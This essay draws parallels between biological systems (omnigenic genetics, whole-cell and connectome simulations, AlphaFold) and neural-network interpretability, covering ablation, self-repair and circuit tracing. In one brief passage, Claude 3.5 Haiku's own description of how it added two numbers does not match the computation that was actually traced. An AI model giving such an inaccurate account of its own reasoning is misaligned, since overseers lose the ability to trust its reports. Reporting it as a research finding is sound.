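In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model to explain why traits such as height depend on thousands of DNA variants with tiny effects. According to *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions*, they started from the finding that variants associated with height, schizophrenia and Crohn's disease were spread across the genome, not concentrated in genes with an obvious role.

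In the model, a limited number of core genes act directly on the trait. Almost every other gene that is active in the relevant tissue affects the core genes slightly, because the cell's regulatory network connects them all. These peripheral genes may outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1 or more. If 100 core genes each account for 10 units of the variation and 10,000 peripheral genes each account for 1, the peripheral genes together account for 10,000 of the 11,000 units, or 91%.

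Part of this was already familiar, because R. A. Fisher had shown in 1918 that many small inherited factors can together produce smooth variation, as *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts. In *Challenges in understanding common disease*, a quantitative geneticist could not see why the 2017 paper had caused such a fuss. Naomi Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that common diseases are more complex than a division into core and peripheral genes implies.

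The network explanation was the newer claim, and some of the researchers who proposed it tested it in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*. They chose traits with well-understood biochemistry, including the level of urate in the blood. Genes known to affect these traits stood out, but even urate had a huge number of genetic contributors with small effects. This counts against a rival explanation, that a disease such as diabetes involves so many genes only because it combines several simpler traits. Other studies have found that most inherited variation in a typical gene's activity comes from variants far from that gene, as the network explanation requires.

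There is strong evidence that most traits have a great many small causes, and fairly good evidence that regulatory networks are one reason. Geneticists have not traced most of these effects through the network to a core gene, and effects this small are very hard to trace. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* describes the usual alternative, a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many variants to predict a trait without explaining it.

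A trait with thousands of causes can still have a good target for treatment. *Challenges in understanding common disease* gives the example of statins, which work well even though many genes affect cholesterol. Common variants of the gene for the enzyme that statins block change cholesterol only slightly, but the drugs lower it a great deal. A part that accounts for little of the ordinary variation may therefore have a large effect when someone changes it drastically. The same could be true of a neuron whose activity hardly varies on ordinary text.

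### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers ablate a part of a neural network by replacing its output with zero, its average value, or its output on other text. The average is often a better choice than zero because later parts of the network may depend on the output's usual level.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does the name task that Merullo and his co-authors later used. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and three "name movers" copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began copying the name.

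They saw something similar in the layers of neurons. The model could still do the task when they removed any one layer after the first, but it failed when they removed all of those layers together.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backup works. The model's score for the correct name was on average 2.57 higher than its score for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of removing each head alone. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by another 0.57, so the backups' response had been making up for part of the loss.

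### Repair or side effect

A larger model shows the same backup behavior. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a model with 7 billion weights while it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the drop in the correct answer's score. The model had been trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected was the cause of such repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns to manage without them.

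The recovery occurred because a later attention layer contributed more and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found the second effect in GPT-2 small, where two heads reduce the score of names that earlier heads, the name movers, have copied. When the name movers are removed, these two heads have less to suppress. They account for 39% of the self-repair in the name task, so much of what looks like backup is reduced suppression.

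Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several families of models on ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the loss, but only partly and very unevenly. For the same head, this repair could be negligible on one token and excessive on another, so removing the head sometimes improved the prediction.

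Some of the repair was just arithmetic, because a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before producing its output. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score of 15, and removing the head makes the stream about 2% smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining 14.5 becomes about 14.8, and the score falls by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect explains perhaps 30% of self-repair. They warn that ablation puts a network into states that real text might never produce, and that some apparent repair may be an artifact of this.

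They also argue that ablation can still be useful because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. Researchers can often identify these parts even if repair hides some of their effect. Induction heads, for example, did not seem to be repaired, though this was only an informal observation.

### Removing heads in combination

Researchers use a formula for networks that closely resembles the geneticists' interaction formula, but they add effects on the score instead of multiplying growth rates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) applied it to the name task in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the effects added up, removing all 144 would have lowered the margin by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was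 working and pushed it toward the wrong name once the circuit was gone, so their importance depends on whether the circuit is intact.

Their results also suggest that the known backup heads may not all compensate for missing name movers. One had six times its usual effect once the name movers were removed, but three others had about the same effect either way. Gong and colleagues replaced the removed outputs differently, which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

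Interactions between pairs do not explain everything either. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) removed groups of heads in different combinations. The largest interaction was between the name movers and the heads that suppress names, which fits the idea of a released brake. But pairwise interactions between groups left 0.32 of the margin unexplained when the removed heads' outputs were replaced with averages, and 0.60 when they were replaced with zeros.

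Redundancy varies a great deal between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on questions about images that contradict common knowledge. In one model, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and 85.5% of these changes could not be reproduced by removing any single head. In another model the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

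The word "redundancy" can also mislead. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) applies it to a network trained on gene activity in cells, because removing two related features together typically had only 74% of the sum of their separate effects. With backup heads, by contrast, removing the parts together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. A yeast geneticist might read the 74% as a sign that the two features belong to one pathway.

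Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impossible. A computer can easily test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads. A model with 459,000 neurons has around 105 billion pairs of neurons.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a set of heads that researchers already consider important. They measure how much every other head matters with that set present and again with it removed, then rank the heads by the increase. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in any measurement of single parts in the intact model. In a broader test, the method's ranking agreed only weakly with the repair they measured.

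### Which removal answers which question

Single removals can test claims about particular parts. In another network trained on gene activity, some attention heads seemed to represent how genes regulate one another. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that removing those heads did less harm than removing 20 random ones. Single removals can also find parts that other methods miss. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of flattery in a language model, found one influential head only by removing it. Two other heads had looked important, but removing them had almost no effect. Single removals cannot rule out that these two heads are backups.

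Suppose a company tries to delete a dangerous skill by switching off a group of neurons, and its chatbot stops helping people forge prescriptions. Other parts may take over on prompts the company has not tried, so it should search for backups in the altered model as well as in the original. To choose which combinations of parts to test, it needs some idea of what the removed neurons did. Wang and colleagues could recognize the backup heads because they already knew that the name mover heads copied names.

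Removing parts can't locate some faults. Lazebnik's out-of-tune radio has all its parts, and removing any of them, alone or together, would only make it worse. Repairing it means knowing the correct settings, which requires a theory of how the radio works. The same may be true of a chatbot that refuses slightly too rarely because thousands of its weights are each a little off.

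## Simulations of whole cells and whole brains

A cell also depends on thousands of settings, such as how fast each enzyme works and how often the cell transcribes each gene. Biologists can test whether they know the parts and the settings by putting them all into one program and comparing the simulated cell with a living one.

### The first whole-cell model

Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012), in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects the human urinary and genital tract. They chose it mainly because it has only 525 genes. They took more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications, and the program filled nearly 3,000 pages, according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells* (2023).

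Biologists understand some cell processes much better than others. Karr and colleagues therefore divided the cell's work into 28 processes and wrote a separate submodel for each, using whatever mathematics suited it. For metabolism, the program searches for reaction rates that let the cell grow well, and it treats the breakdown of RNA and proteins as random events. In every simulated second, the program shares out the available molecules among the submodels, runs each one separately and then updates the cell. It repeats this thousands of times, until the cell divides. The method assumes that the processes barely affect one another within a second but do affect one another over an hour, a property Simon called near-decomposability.

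The simulation produced a pattern that nobody had programmed. The time before a cell began copying its DNA varied by 64% from cell to cell, and the copying time by 39%, but the length of the whole cycle varied by only 9%. Karr and colleagues found that cells that start copying late have meanwhile stockpiled the building blocks of DNA, so they copy it faster. They also found that the 28 processes together used only 44% of the energy that growing cells had been measured to produce.

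### What the wrong predictions were good for

Karr and colleagues then disabled each gene in the simulation. The model was right 79% of the time about whether the bacterium could live without the gene. Most of the genes are essential, so this is only slightly better than answering "essential" every time. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 370 essential genes in a genome that encodes 476 proteins, which would make that answer right about 78% of the time. The model's answers were still informative, because they matched the experiments much better than the same mix of answers given at random would have.

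A follow-up study, *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model* (2013), had the same problem. Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues measured the growth rates of 86 living strains, each with one gene disrupted. The simulated growth rate was statistically indistinguishable from the real one for 84% of the strains, but guessing that every strain grows at the normal rate would have been right for 94%.

The errors were more useful than the score. One disrupted gene, *thyA*, encodes an enzyme that makes a building block of DNA. The simulated bacterium grew faster without this gene than the real one did, because a second enzyme could make the same building block. Sanghvi and colleagues suspected that this backup enzyme was slower than they had assumed, since they had taken its rate from a distantly related organism. They used the model to calculate the rate that would fit the observed growth, did the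 same for two other enzymes, and then made all three and measured their rates. The measurements broadly agreed with the predictions and differed from the original values by factors of ten to ten thousand. For one enzyme, the predicted rate was 0.46 reactions per second and the measured rate was 0.80.

Sanghvi and colleagues point out that three cases is a small number. But the cases show that a mechanistic simulation can be useful even when a crude guess scores better. Each submodel encodes what its builders believe about one process, so when a prediction is wrong, they have only a few beliefs to check.

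### A larger bacterium

*E. coli* has many more genes than *M. genitalium*, but biologists have measured it far more thoroughly. Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues modeled it in *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* (2020). The model covers 1,214 genes, or 43% of the well-annotated ones, and has more than 19,000 parameters, all from measurements of *E. coli*. Only 27.5% of the values in the earlier *M. genitalium* model came from the organism it simulated.

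With the published parameter values, the simulated cells took 125 minutes to double, while real ones take 44. To see which parameters affected growth, the researchers changed a tenth of them at random, 20,000 times. Many hardly mattered, but those for ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) and for the enzyme that transcribes genes did. They then chose new transcription rates for these parts that gave the right doubling time, so the doubling time was no longer a prediction. The new rates also gave numbers of ribosomes and transcribing enzymes that matched measurements the researchers had held back.

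The model also complicates what "essential" means. A knockout shows that a cell cannot do without a gene forever, but the cell may do without the gene's protein for a while. More than half of the genes in the model are transcribed less than once per cell cycle on average, including 72 essential ones. For example, *pabB*, a gene needed to make the vitamin folate, is transcribed an average of 0.66 times per cycle. If transcription is random, a cell has an e^(−0.66), or 52%, chance of going through a whole cycle without transcribing it. In the simulation, the enzyme sometimes disappeared, and the cell lived on its store of folate compounds until it made more.

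Some predictions were about quantities nobody had measured. For six proteins, the rest of the data conflicted with the standard rule for estimating how long a protein lasts. Macklin and colleagues predicted that three would last longer than the rule suggested and three would break down sooner, and laboratory measurements confirmed all six predictions. *Whole-cell modeling of E. coli colonies enables quantification of single-cell heterogeneity* (2023) later extended the model to whole colonies and their responses to antibiotics.

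### Genes that a cell needs for unknown reasons

Models can include only functions that someone has already discovered. To find out how much is missing, biologists can remove everything a cell doesn't need and count the remaining parts they can't explain. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute did this with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a relative of *M. genitalium* that infects goats. They reduced a synthetic version of its genome from 901 genes to 473. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, grows in a rich laboratory broth, but its population takes about three hours to double instead of one.

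Hutchison and colleagues could not assign a specific function to 149 (31%) of the minimal cell's 473 genes. According to *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* (2019), they had a general idea of what 84 of these did, such as that the protein binds to DNA, and no idea for the other 65. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* (2019) found a similar share in *E. coli*, with no experimental evidence of function for 35% of genes. But *E. coli* may not need many of those genes in the laboratory, whereas the minimal cell needs almost all of its genes.

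Several groups have since reduced the number, partly by studying JCVI-syn3A, a sturdier version with 493 genes, although the groups have not always counted the same thing.

| Year | What was counted | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | JCVI-syn3.0, no specific function known | 149 of 473 |
| 2016 | JCVI-syn3.0, not even a general function known | 65 of 473 |
| 2019 | JCVI-syn3A, function unclear | 91 of 452 that encode proteins |
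| 2022 | JCVI-syn3A, essential and of unknown function | 30 |
| 2026 | JCVI-syn3.0, still without an informative annotation | 56 of 438 that encode proteins |

*Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* gives the 2019 count, and *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* (2023) reviews the work that produced the 2022 count. The 56 is comparable to the 65, not the 149. Mushegian and colleagues found informative similarities for 16 of the 56, partly from computer-predicted protein shapes. If all of these are correct, 40 genes remain completely unexplained after ten years. Several of the 16 are still puzzling because the protein resembles a known enzyme but lacks the part it would need to work.

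Some of the solved cases involved functions that the original inventory had overlooked. *Metabolite Damage and Damage Control in a Minimal Genome* (2022) found that the cell needs enzymes to repair or remove molecules damaged by side reactions. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, argue that researchers could find more functions by thinking like engineers about what a working cell requires, while expecting evolved, makeshift solutions.

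Other genes may only appear essential. Disrupting a gene can interfere with its neighbor, so the cell may die because it lacks the neighbor's protein. Bacteria also carry pairs of genes that make a toxin and its antitoxin. Deleting the antitoxin gene kills the cell, although a cell without the toxin might not need the antitoxin. Similarly, the position of the switch in Lazebnik's radio determines which part is necessary.

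### A complete cell cycle in space

The whole-cell models described so far mostly leave out where molecules are. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, March 2026) simulated JCVI-syn3A in three dimensions through a complete cycle of growth, DNA copying and division. Each run took up to six days to compute. The simulated cycle's length was, on average, within about two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*.

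The 50 simulated cells all differed because chance affects individual reactions. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* describes the division of molecules between daughter cells as close to a coin toss for each molecule. If the mother cell has 100 copies of a protein, each daughter therefore gets about 50, give or take 5. With only four copies, there is a one in eight chance that one daughter gets none.

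The simulation leaves out some known processes and includes at least one invented one. Nobody knows exactly how this bacterium separates the two copies of its chromosome, so the researchers added an artificial force that pushes them apart. Two months later, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (2026) still described the relative importance of the possible mechanisms in bacteria as unsettled. A simulated cell can therefore divide at the right time even though its builders don't know exactly how the real cell performs a crucial step.

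### Virtual cells without mechanisms

Many researchers now leave out the mechanism and train neural networks to predict how a cell responds when someone changes its genes. These programs are often called virtual cells. The best known are foundation models, which learn first from measurements of gene activity in millions of cells and then from a smaller number of experiments.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models. They used data from an experiment in which other researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in cancer cells. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of the remaining pairs.

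The competing baseline added the effects of the two single-gene changes on a logarithmic scale. If raising gene A's activity doubles the activity of a third gene and raising gene B's triples it, the baseline predicts that raising both will increase it sixfold. Yeast geneticists make the same assumption when they multiply the growth rates of two single mutants. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline. The baseline is hard to beat on average because only 5,035 of 124,000 measurements, about 4%, differed detectably from its predictions. But none of the models was better at finding these exceptions than a baseline that always predicted no change.

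The second test was to predict the effects of single genes whose effects were not in the training data. None of the models tested consistently did better than predicting the average response to the genes in the training data. The best predictions came from a simple linear model that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had first fitted to gene-disruption experiments on another type of cell. Data from experiments that changed genes were evidently more useful for this task than a much larger collection of passive observations.

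*Systema* (2025) similarly found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets, and Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, reported that a simple method beat the best deep-learning methods. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In April, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) pointed to new benchmarks on which foundation models do better by some measures, and described the question as open. In July, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) examined a related task, in which a program is given data on how some groups of cells respond to a stimulus and must predict how another group will respond. A method without a neural network did at least as well as the deep-learning models on four datasets.

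The mechanistic models also did worse than crude guesses on some measures, so comparisons with simple baselines do not show that either approach is better. The approaches differ in what researchers can do after an error. Researchers traced the error about *thyA* to one enzyme whose rate was wrong. When a learned virtual cell makes a wrong prediction about a pair of genes, there is usually no specific assumption about the cell to correct.

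### The worm and the fly

The connectome, a map of every nerve cell and the connections between them, is another kind of parts list. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and John White and colleagues published most of its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can derive the worm's full behavior from it.

One reason is that the diagram shows where connections are but not what they do. It often doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell, and with 20 such connections there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions of the circuit. Many of the worm's nerve cells also respond gradually instead of firing all-or-nothing pulses, so a simulation must include each cell's electrical properties. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's nerve cells one at a time while recording from the others. The signals often differed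 from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because cells also release molecules that bypass the wiring and act on other cells at a distance.

A simple simulation of a fruit fly's brain has worked surprisingly well. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 nerve cells with about 50 million connections. All the cells follow the same rule. Each incoming pulse raises or lowers a cell's voltage in proportion to the number of connections from the sender, the voltage drifts back toward its resting level, and the cell fires if it crosses a threshold. The researchers treated each cell as excitatory or inhibitory based on the chemical it releases, which software had estimated from microscope images. They adjusted only one number, the strength per connection.

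When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the activity spread to the motor nerve cells that extend the fly's mouthparts. The simulation also predicted which cells in between would take part and how different tastes would interact. The team tested many of these predictions by switching cells on or off in living flies, and most were right. The simulation also predicted parts of the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

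Knowing the sign of most connections helped the fly simulation, though the fly's size clearly did not. It also helped to ask a question that the wiring could largely answer, namely which cells a signal reaches on a fairly short path from a sense organ to a muscle. The simulation ignores most differences between cells and most chemical signals that travel outside the connections, and its cells are silent until someone activates them. It would be a poor guide to hunger or sleep, which depend heavily on what it leaves out. People who simulate the worm have usually wanted it to crawl, turn and find food, which also requires a body and values for many unknown settings.

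Researchers can estimate some of the missing settings by training a simulation on a task the circuit is known to perform. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network using the connectome's wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits, then trained the unknown properties of the cells until the network could detect motion in videos. The network's activity agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies, although the researchers had not used any recordings in training.

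### Starting with a perfect simulation

Interpretability researchers already have the exact simulation that these biologists are working toward. A neural network's weights give the sign and strength of every connection, which the worm's wiring diagram lacks, so anyone who has the weights can run the network itself. Interpretability research is still needed because running a network is not the same as understanding it.

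Whole-cell models are informative because their builders had to write down what they believed about each process. The program that runs a neural network encodes no such beliefs. Its behavior can never differ from the network's, so running it can't show a researcher that she has misunderstood something. Karr and colleagues had to analyze their whole-cell simulation after running it to learn why cell cycles have such regular lengths. They noticed the pattern, compared the phases of the cycle and found that the stockpiling of DNA building blocks explains it. Nearly all the work of understanding a neural network is this kind of analysis.

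### Replacement models and attribution graphs

One way to restore the chance of being wrong is to build a second model from parts that people can read. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a set of features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce what a language model's layers of neurons compute. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. They then replaced the neurons with these features and called the result a replacement model.

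The replacement is only approximate. For a small 18-layer test model, the largest version had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction at each layer for what the features fail to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each attention head draws on, at their values in the original model. The output on that one prompt then matches the original model's exactly. But the corrections have no interpretation, and they serve much the same purpose as the artificial force that separates the minimal cell's chromosomes.

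Once the attention patterns are fixed, a source feature with activation a and a connection of weight w to a target feature contributes a × w to the target's input, and the contributions from all sources add up. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the prompt to the output, after the researchers have removed the minor ones.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Running the model repeatedly would have produced the same sum and the same incorrect description without revealing the two paths.

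A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers have to check it against the original model. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the original model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. In the tests in living flies, researchers also used a simplified model to choose an intervention and then tried it on the real system.

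Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this figure does not estimate the success rate for everything people ask a chatbot. Even in the successful cases, they say, the graphs show only a small part of what the model does. On other prompts, too much of the computation passes through the uninterpreted corrections, or the important step is where an attention head attends, which the method takes as given. Tracing circuits directly through neurons, as Arora and colleagues do, avoids the corrections because it uses the original model, but it still leaves the attention patterns unexplained.

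## Protein structure prediction without a theory of folding

Neural networks have predicted the shapes of proteins far better than the learned virtual cells have predicted the effects of genes. A protein's shape largely determines what it can do, and measuring one in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 a network called AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them, which no theory of folding could do.

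### Three folding problems

"The protein folding problem" can refer to any of three questions: which structure a sequence of amino acids takes, how the chain folds into it, or how the forces between atoms favor that structure over all others (the physical code). AlphaFold predicts the structure, which answers only the first question.

Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen and colleagues unfolded ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts RNA, with chemicals that also broke the four bonds joining distant parts of its chain. When they removed the chemicals, the enzyme refolded and recovered its activity. The eight amino acids that form the bonds can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways, so chance is unlikely to explain the recovery. Anfinsen concluded that a protein's amino acid sequence determines its structure, and that the protein settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy, the quantity that determines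 which state is stable at a given temperature.

Later in the 1960s, Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot find this arrangement by trying every possible one. If each of 100 links can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible arrangements. Trying them all at 10¹³ a second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

The usual answer is that energy guides the search. If we picture energy as height, the possible arrangements form a rough funnel. Partly correct arrangements are usually lower than wrong ones, so the chain can move downhill from almost anywhere. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi showed with a simple model that a small bias is enough. Suppose each wrong position raises the energy by twice the thermal energy. Each of a link's two wrong positions is then e⁻², or 0.14, times as likely as the right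 one, so the effective number of choices falls from 3 to 1.27. That leaves about 1.27¹⁰⁰, or 25 billion, arrangements, which the chain could try in a few milliseconds at Levinthal's rate.

This resolves the paradox, but a biologist can't use it to predict which structure a particular sequence takes, because the calculation assumes that the correct position of each link is already known. Simulating the forces directly can work for small proteins. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of 12 of them. For most proteins the computation takes too long, and small errors in the forces add up. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun turning to statistical methods by around 2010.

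### From related sequences to coordinates

The most important statistical method uses evolution. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the first one negative, the two repel, and a second mutation that makes the other positive can restore the attraction. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart along the chain. This lets researchers guess which positions touch by aligning related sequences, without calculating any forces.

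Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how AlphaFold 2 gets from such sequences to a structure:

1. Search programs collect related sequences from databases and line them up, with one row per sequence and one column per position. They also look for known structures of related proteins.
2. The network sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. A protein of 200 amino acids has 40,000 entries.
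3. A stack of 48 blocks updates both tables. Each block revises the pair table using patterns in the aligned sequences, and the pair table in turn affects which positions the network compares. The blocks also update pairs in triangles, because the distances have to fit together. If A is 5 units from B and B is 6 from C, A cannot be more than 11 from C.
4. Another module turns the tables into coordinates. It places every amino acid at the same point as a loose piece, then repeatedly moves and turns the pieces. The chain may come apart for a while, which makes rearrangement easier.
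5. The network feeds the result back into the first block and repeats the process three times. It also estimates how accurate each part of the structure is.

A conventional program then adjusts the atoms using approximate physical forces. This is the only step that explicitly calculates forces, and it removes impossible bonds but does not make the structure more accurate by the usual measures.

Jumper and colleagues entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 angstroms (ten-billionths of a meter), less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 angstroms. The next best method's median error was 2.8 angstroms. AlphaFold 2 was substantially less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

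Jumper and colleagues also trained a separate module to read out a structure after each block. For one protein, the final structure appeared within the first few blocks. For another, from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces through most of its blocks. These intermediate structures do not show how proteins fold, because they are stages in a computation that starts from related sequences, which a real chain does not have.

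AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and ligands (molecules, such as drugs, that bind to a protein). It placed 80.5% of the ligands in a standard benchmark within 2 angstroms of the right position, and 93.2% when given the location of the binding site, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. ESMFold replaces the aligned sequences with a protein language model, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids. Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly a ligand binds. *Data driven selection of consensus docking pipelines for structure based hit identification* reports that its accuracy is close to that of physics-based calculations and that it runs more than 1,000 times as fast.

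### Whether the networks learned physics

AlphaFold 2 may have learned part of the physical code from examples. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that the network contains a learned energy function and needs related sequences mainly to solve Levinthal's search problem. They tested this by giving the network a sequence and a candidate structure but no related sequences. The candidates came from a collection of thousands of structures, of varying quality, for each of 133 proteins. If the network had learned how well a sequence fits a structure, its confidence should have been highest for the best candidates.

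The rank correlation between a score based on AlphaFold's confidence and the candidates' true quality averaged 0.925, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The average for Rosetta, a widely used hand-designed energy function, was 0.760. AlphaFold predicted these proteins poorly when it had neither candidates nor related sequences, so it could rank good structures that it could not find. This is strong evidence that AlphaFold does more than copy the structures of relatives. But Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for any score that is best near the true structure, not for physical free energy. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* concludes that AlphaFold's energy function probably resembles the natural one only near stable structures.

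Proteins that switch between two folds are a harder test, because a good energy function should favor both. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 such proteins, most or all of which were probably in the training data. Even after more than 280,000 predictions, AlphaFold produced both folds for only 32 of them. For seven proteins outside the training data, it produced both folds for one.

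Selecting predictions by their confidence scores made the results worse. With the most successful method, about 30% of all predictions matched neither real fold, compared with nearly 70% of the highest-ranked predictions. Chakravarty and colleagues also found that, of each protein's two real folds, AlphaFold favored the one with lower energy only half the time.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered binding sites so that the ligand should no longer fit. In one protein, they replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy. They then ran AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks, and separately simulated the physical forces.

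| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | ATP bound in the simulation | What the four networks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% of the time | ATP in the binding site |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP still in the site |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0% | Two left ATP fully in the site, two shifted it slightly |
| Amino acids with dissimilar properties | 0% | ATP still in the site |

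The glycine result is weak evidence against the networks, since ATP often stayed bound in the simulation too. The last two rows are much stronger evidence, and some of those predictions had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues repeated the three changes on 285 protein–ligand pairs with AlphaFold 3. More than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in place.

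The networks did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar, which should weaken its binding, Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first was added. They count this as the expected response, but in their simulation the sugar with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time. Chai-1 therefore responded to the change, but not by the right amount.

These findings are compatible with those of Roney and Ovchinnikov, who withheld related sequences and so forced AlphaFold to rely on whatever it had learned about how well a sequence fits a structure. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few amino acids hardly alters which relatives a database search finds, so most of the input still indicates the original structure. A network can contain a useful approximation to physics and still give it too little weight when familiar patterns are available.

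### What protein models compute

*From conservation scores to language models* reports that in some attention heads of protein language models, up to 63% of the strongest links joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. This correlation doesn't show that the network uses those links.

Zhang, Wayment-Steele, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, studied ESM-2, the language model inside ESMFold. They began with 18 proteins that lack a piece because of alternative splicing. One is a version of myoglobin missing two helices, which leaves an oily patch exposed to water, so the rest of the chain would probably not hold its normal shape. ESMFold and AlphaFold 2 both predicted that it would.

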